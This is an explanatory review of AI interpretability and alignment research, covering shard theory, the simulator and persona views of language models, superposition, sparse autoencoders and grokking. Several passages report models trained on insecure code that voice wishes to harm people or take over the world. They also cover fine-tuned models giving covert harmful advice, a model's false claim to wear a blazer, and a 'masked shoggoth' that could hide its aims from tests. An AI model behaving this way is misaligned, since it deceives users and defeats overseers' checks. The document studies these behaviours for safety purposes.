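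A later study of the same network, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, put the mouse in an empty maze. Nearby cheese strongly affected the mouse's direction, while distant cheese had hardly any effect. The effect on the network's activations dropped off at about four squares along the diagonal. This fits the idea of an influence that is active only in some contexts. The study also predicted that the later layers would lose track of cheese that was too far away to matter. But simple classifiers, called probes, could detect cheese from the activations of every layer, with perfect accuracy at most layers and 90% accuracy at the output. The study notes that shard theory still has no precise definition of a shard in terms of a network's parts. Without one, it is hard to say what result would show that a network has no shards.

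In 2025 and 2026, other researchers studied how language models get their values and habits from training. They described the results in terms of characters, an idea several of them trace to janus.

### GPT as a simulator

In "Simulators", janus compared GPT with the standard descriptions of advanced AI and found that none of them fitted. An agent pursues a goal, but GPT will write a smuggler's plans as readily as a customs officer's, and both sets of plans disappear when the scene changes. A genie carries out commands, which is only one of many patterns GPT can continue. GPT isn't a tool either, because nobody built it for a specific job.

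An oracle is meant to give true answers, whereas pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, including text that is wrong. Suppose that 70% of the people who answer a question in the training data make the same mistake, and the rest get it right. Under the error measure used in pretraining, a model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.7 has an average error of about 0.61. A model that gives it a probability of only 0.1, because it has identified the right answer, has an average error of about 1.64. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the mistake as often as people do.

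Janus proposed calling GPT a "simulator". To generate text, a program picks a token according to GPT's predictions, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Janus called the characters, conversations and arguments that develop in the text "simulacra". GPT relates to them as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. People attribute a failed exam to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, GPT may give a wrong answer because it is simulating a character who would get the question wrong.

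One user found that GPT-3 gave a correct answer straight away when told to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. This fits the view that GPT continues a text, since the instruction changes which answer is likely to come next. It should not have helped an oracle that was already giving its best answer. A failed test therefore shows only that one prompt did not bring out an ability. Today's models, which have had much more training to answer well, depend less on such tricks.

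The prediction orthogonality thesis, as janus called it, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor need not produce better or more capable characters, since it also takes skill to predict a foolish person accurately. The model itself should not seek power in order to predict better, either. During pretraining, its predictions don't affect what it has to predict next, so training doesn't reward it for making the world, or even the next sentence, easier to predict.

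This last argument is the most important for safety but also the most limited, because it applies only to pretraining and assumes that training produced a model that only predicts. Janus left open what happens when developers then use reinforcement learning, which, unlike pretraining, scores a model on the results of its actions. Even if the simulator has no goals, a simulated villain who can send emails is dangerous.

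### Models trained to play one character

ChatGPT came out three months after the post. In a January 2023 essay, "Janus' Simulators", Scott Alexander described it as GPT playing the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, much as it might play Darth Vader. The assistant is right when it says it is an AI, but on this view it says so because that fits the character, not because the network has examined itself.

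Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in "Role play with large language models", which *Nature* published in November 2023. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions has to think of an object. If the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it had only narrowed the possibilities and not picked an object at the start as a person would. They also warned that a chatbot with the means to act could do as much harm when playing a character who wants to survive as a person who really wants to survive.

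Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah have since named the idea and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They say that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit janus and others with the idea. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular response to a request, they ask what sort of character would respond that way, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

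This explains why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, because the model was now just following instructions. This comparison is the best evidence, since the model learns the same output in both cases and only what that output implies about the speaker differs. Marks and his co-authors also mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

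*Story Imprinting* (2026) says that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person is insulted and starts to give subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. In ordinary chats afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. A well-behaved assistant would also write such stories on request, so they should have revealed little about the Assistant's character.

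Resemblance also mattered. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained Assistant picked up the bee habit more than the crow habit. It also took on more from characters with ties to elite universities than from otherwise identical characters with ties to other universities. These findings partly support janus's picture, because the model seems to represent the Assistant among human characters. But they also suggest that traits can pass from the other characters to the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a related worry, that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers and may bring in values nobody intended.

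The character is not completely stable either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how Assistant-like a model's internal activity was, and found that Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress. Developers can also choose other characters. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method for training small open models to take on any of 11 personas, using written principles and then text in which the model reflects on its own character.

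### Looking behind the character

Marks and his co-authors are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe two extremes. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Both could produce the same conversations, so reading more conversations of the same kind will not show which is right. Similarly, as long as the cheese was in the corner, the maze network's mouse behaved the same way whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner.

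Testing a model in new situations can distinguish some of these possibilities, as moving the cheese did. But a model that conceals its aims may behave well in those situations too, so researchers also look inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions could be read from a model's activations as accurately before the later training as after it. Both results fit the view that the Assistant reuses what pretraining built. However, finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. The probes in the maze network found the cheese even when it was too far away to affect where the mouse went, and researchers had to change the activations directly to learn which ones affected its path.

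## Experiments on small networks

Researchers who look inside a network first have to decide which parts to examine. The obvious choice is the neuron, which produces one number, its activation, for each input. In image classifiers, some neurons respond to just one thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the paper's own small language model responds to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue, so someone who sees it fire cannot tell which of these the text contains.

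Superposition would explain such neurons. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, some features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues set out to show that networks do this. They trained tiny networks on features they had invented, so they could compare the features a network stored with a complete list, which nobody has for a real language model.

### Storing features in too few dimensions

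In their main experiment, the input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out. The bias *b* shifts each output by a constant. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimizes the loss

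*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs, where *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers gave to feature *i*.

A case with two features and one dimension shows why sharing a dimension can help. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and off (0) otherwise, and both matter equally. The network stores the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Its outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

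| Features | *h* | Outputs | Squared error | Probability if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0.0025 |

The network fails only when both features are on, because they cancel out, so its expected squared error is 2*p*². A network that uses the whole dimension for one feature, and always outputs 0 for the other, has an expected error of *p*. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05 the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without, but at *p* = 0.8 it is 1.28 with sharing and 0.8 without. The network that drops a feature can reduce its error to *p*(1 − *p*) by using its bias to output that feature's average value, *p*, instead of 0. Sharing without a bias then gives a lower error only when *p* is below one third.

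Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, the network would output 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 when only the first feature is present. The expected error of sharing would then be 2*p*, which is always higher than the error from dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

They trained networks on a version of this case, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks either used the dimension for one feature or stored the two features in opposite directions, and the change between these solutions was abrupt. The error of each arrangement changes smoothly with sparsity, but the best arrangement switches where two of the error curves cross, as it does at one half in the example above.

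### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

A network with two dimensions for five features stores only the two most important, at right angles, when trained on features that are nearly always on. When all five are equally important and each is on 5% of the time, the network stores all of them, in directions that form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones. If one feature becomes rare enough, the network drops it and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs.

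Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and calculated how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with no interference scores 1, and a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. Several of these shapes also solve the physics problem of how electrons on a sphere spread out as far apart as possible.

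Real features are not all equally common, and many occur together. In further experiments, networks tended to store features at right angles if they occurred together. Features that never occur together can't cancel each other out, and networks tended to put these in opposite directions. The researchers expected superposition to carry over to real models, but they were much less sure that the geometry would. They thought the neat shapes were probably due in part to their artificial set-up.

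### Calculating in superposition

A network that could only store features this way would have to unpack them before using them. To test whether a network can also calculate with them, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. The simplest method uses two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 of them. Many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others, much like the neurons in language models that look easy to interpret when only their strongest activations are checked.

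Superposition may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network go wrong. When features overlap, an attacker can distort an important one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. As superposition formed in the toy networks, their vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to say how much of the problem in real networks comes from superposition, since there are other explanations.

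### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic was interested in superposition for safety reasons. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could begin to show that certain mechanisms, such as one for deceiving people, play no part in its decisions. Elhage and colleagues proposed training models without superposition, or training ordinary models and separating the features afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues first trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but to their disappointment, many neurons were still polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. The researchers explained this with an example of one neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network can predict that feature's token with certainty but must split its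 probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average error of 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the average error is 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

They had more success with the second approach, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations *h* from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It minimizes

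|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *z*ᵢ is how strongly it uses direction *i*, and λ sets the penalty for using many. It is close to the toy model in reverse, since it expands a few numbers into many features. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion sets of activations. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 in detail and found that a typical feature was easier to interpret than a typical neuron.

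In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model and extracted millions of features. *EIS XIII* (2024) objected that well-chosen examples did not show that the method could compete with other methods at tasks that would improve safety.

Researchers ran such comparisons in 2025, with mostly disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes trained on labelled examples, and the team gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

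agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, called the turn against them an overcorrection, because their purpose is to discover which concepts a model uses. A probe can find only what a researcher already knows to look for, so a test on a known concept says little about discovery.

For discovery, though, a more serious problem is that two dictionaries often contain different features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, a second autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the first one's features. Common and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Features can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead.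 Neither dictionary can then serve as the complete list that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, and a safety check would be most likely to miss the rare features. One remedy researchers are trying is to train the language model and its autoencoder together so that features interfere less.

The same survey describes superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis. Autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not prove that superposition is present. The experiments on toy networks proved that training can produce superposition, and they gave good reason to expect it wherever features are numerous and rare. But to confirm it in a large model, researchers would need to know how many features the model has.

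### Addition on a clock face

Nanda and Lieberum also used a small network, but they let training determine how it solved its task. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind GPT. It had 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between tokens. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs left out of training rose to nearly 100%.

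The final figures come from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which found that the network adds numbers by turning them into rotations. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and the hand points to 3, which is 15 modulo 12. The network adds modulo 113, so its clock has 113 hours.

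The network does not handle angles directly. It first converts each number *a* into two waves, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets the frequency. The attention heads and neurons then combine the waves for *a* and *b* according to two standard identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

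For 8 and 7 on an ordinary clock, the cosine of the two angles added together is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which gives an angle of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by 8 would score 0.998, and the right answer would score 1. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is too high by 8 would score about 1.4.

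### The evidence for the algorithm

The researchers had not expected this method and recovered it from the weights. The part of the network that represents the input numbers makes substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts use five of those. A formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons. A sum of the five predicted waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

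They also changed the network to check whether it depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing. Unlike the probes in the maze network, these tests show that the network uses what the researchers found and needs little else. Some details remain unexplained, including the neurons that fit no single frequency well.

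### Before the sudden success

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies from each version's output and measured how much worse it did on its training examples. The drop showed how much that version relied on the waves rather than on memorization.

They divided training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized, and removing the waves made little difference. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on the waves more and more, although its results on both familiar and new examples barely changed. In the cleanup phase, up to about pass 14,000, it lost what it had memorized and its performance on new examples suddenly improved. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, probably drives the cleanup. Memorizing and using the waves both fit the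 training examples, but the waves need smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

The ability appeared suddenly, as Soares expects important abilities to, but the mechanism behind it had developed gradually. The researchers could see this only once they knew the finished algorithm, and they had no way to predict when the ability would appear.

In the original 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum speculated that such jumps are common. A mechanism with several parts may form abruptly because each part is of little use until the others exist, and a large model's smooth progress might be the sum of many small jumps. When they trained a network to add five-digit numbers, its error on each digit of the answer fell suddenly and at a different time.

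### Other networks and larger models

Different networks can learn modular addition in different ways. Even those that use waves can use different frequencies, which gives them very different weights. In 2023, "The Clock and the Pizza", by Zhong and colleagues, reported that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm, or several at once. "A Toy Model of Universality", by Chughtai and colleagues, studied a wider class of operations and found that networks learned solutions from a single family, but that it was arbitrary which of these a given network learned.

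In 2026, Barez and colleagues described a similar situation for networks in general. There is good evidence that different networks arrive at similar algorithms and patterns of computation, but less evidence that they represent information in the same way, and recent studies have found that the measurements behind this stronger claim are fragile. Someone who has fully explained one network may therefore have to redo much of the work for the next.

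In his later review of the grokking post, Nanda was proud of the work but thought that people often overrated it. He saw its main value as proof that researchers can recover a complicated and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But the techniques were specific to modular addition and of little use on real models. He also thought it misleading to treat grokking as a key to how language models learn. Grokking needs a lot of repetition and the right amount of data. With slightly more data a network generalizes straight away, and with slightly less it memorizes. Even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret than the addition network, and he thought there was little left to gain from further work on such artificial tasks.

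By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had also given up trying to understand a model completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should test their methods on current models, using measurable tasks that connect to a safety goal. He cited Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. In that study, a simple form of steering, which changes the model's activations along a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods.

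Like the toy models, steering and linear probes rely on the assumption that a network represents a property as a direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list cases where it fails. The assumption has proved more useful in large models than the pentagons or the clock, and researchers can apply it without a complete list of a model's features.
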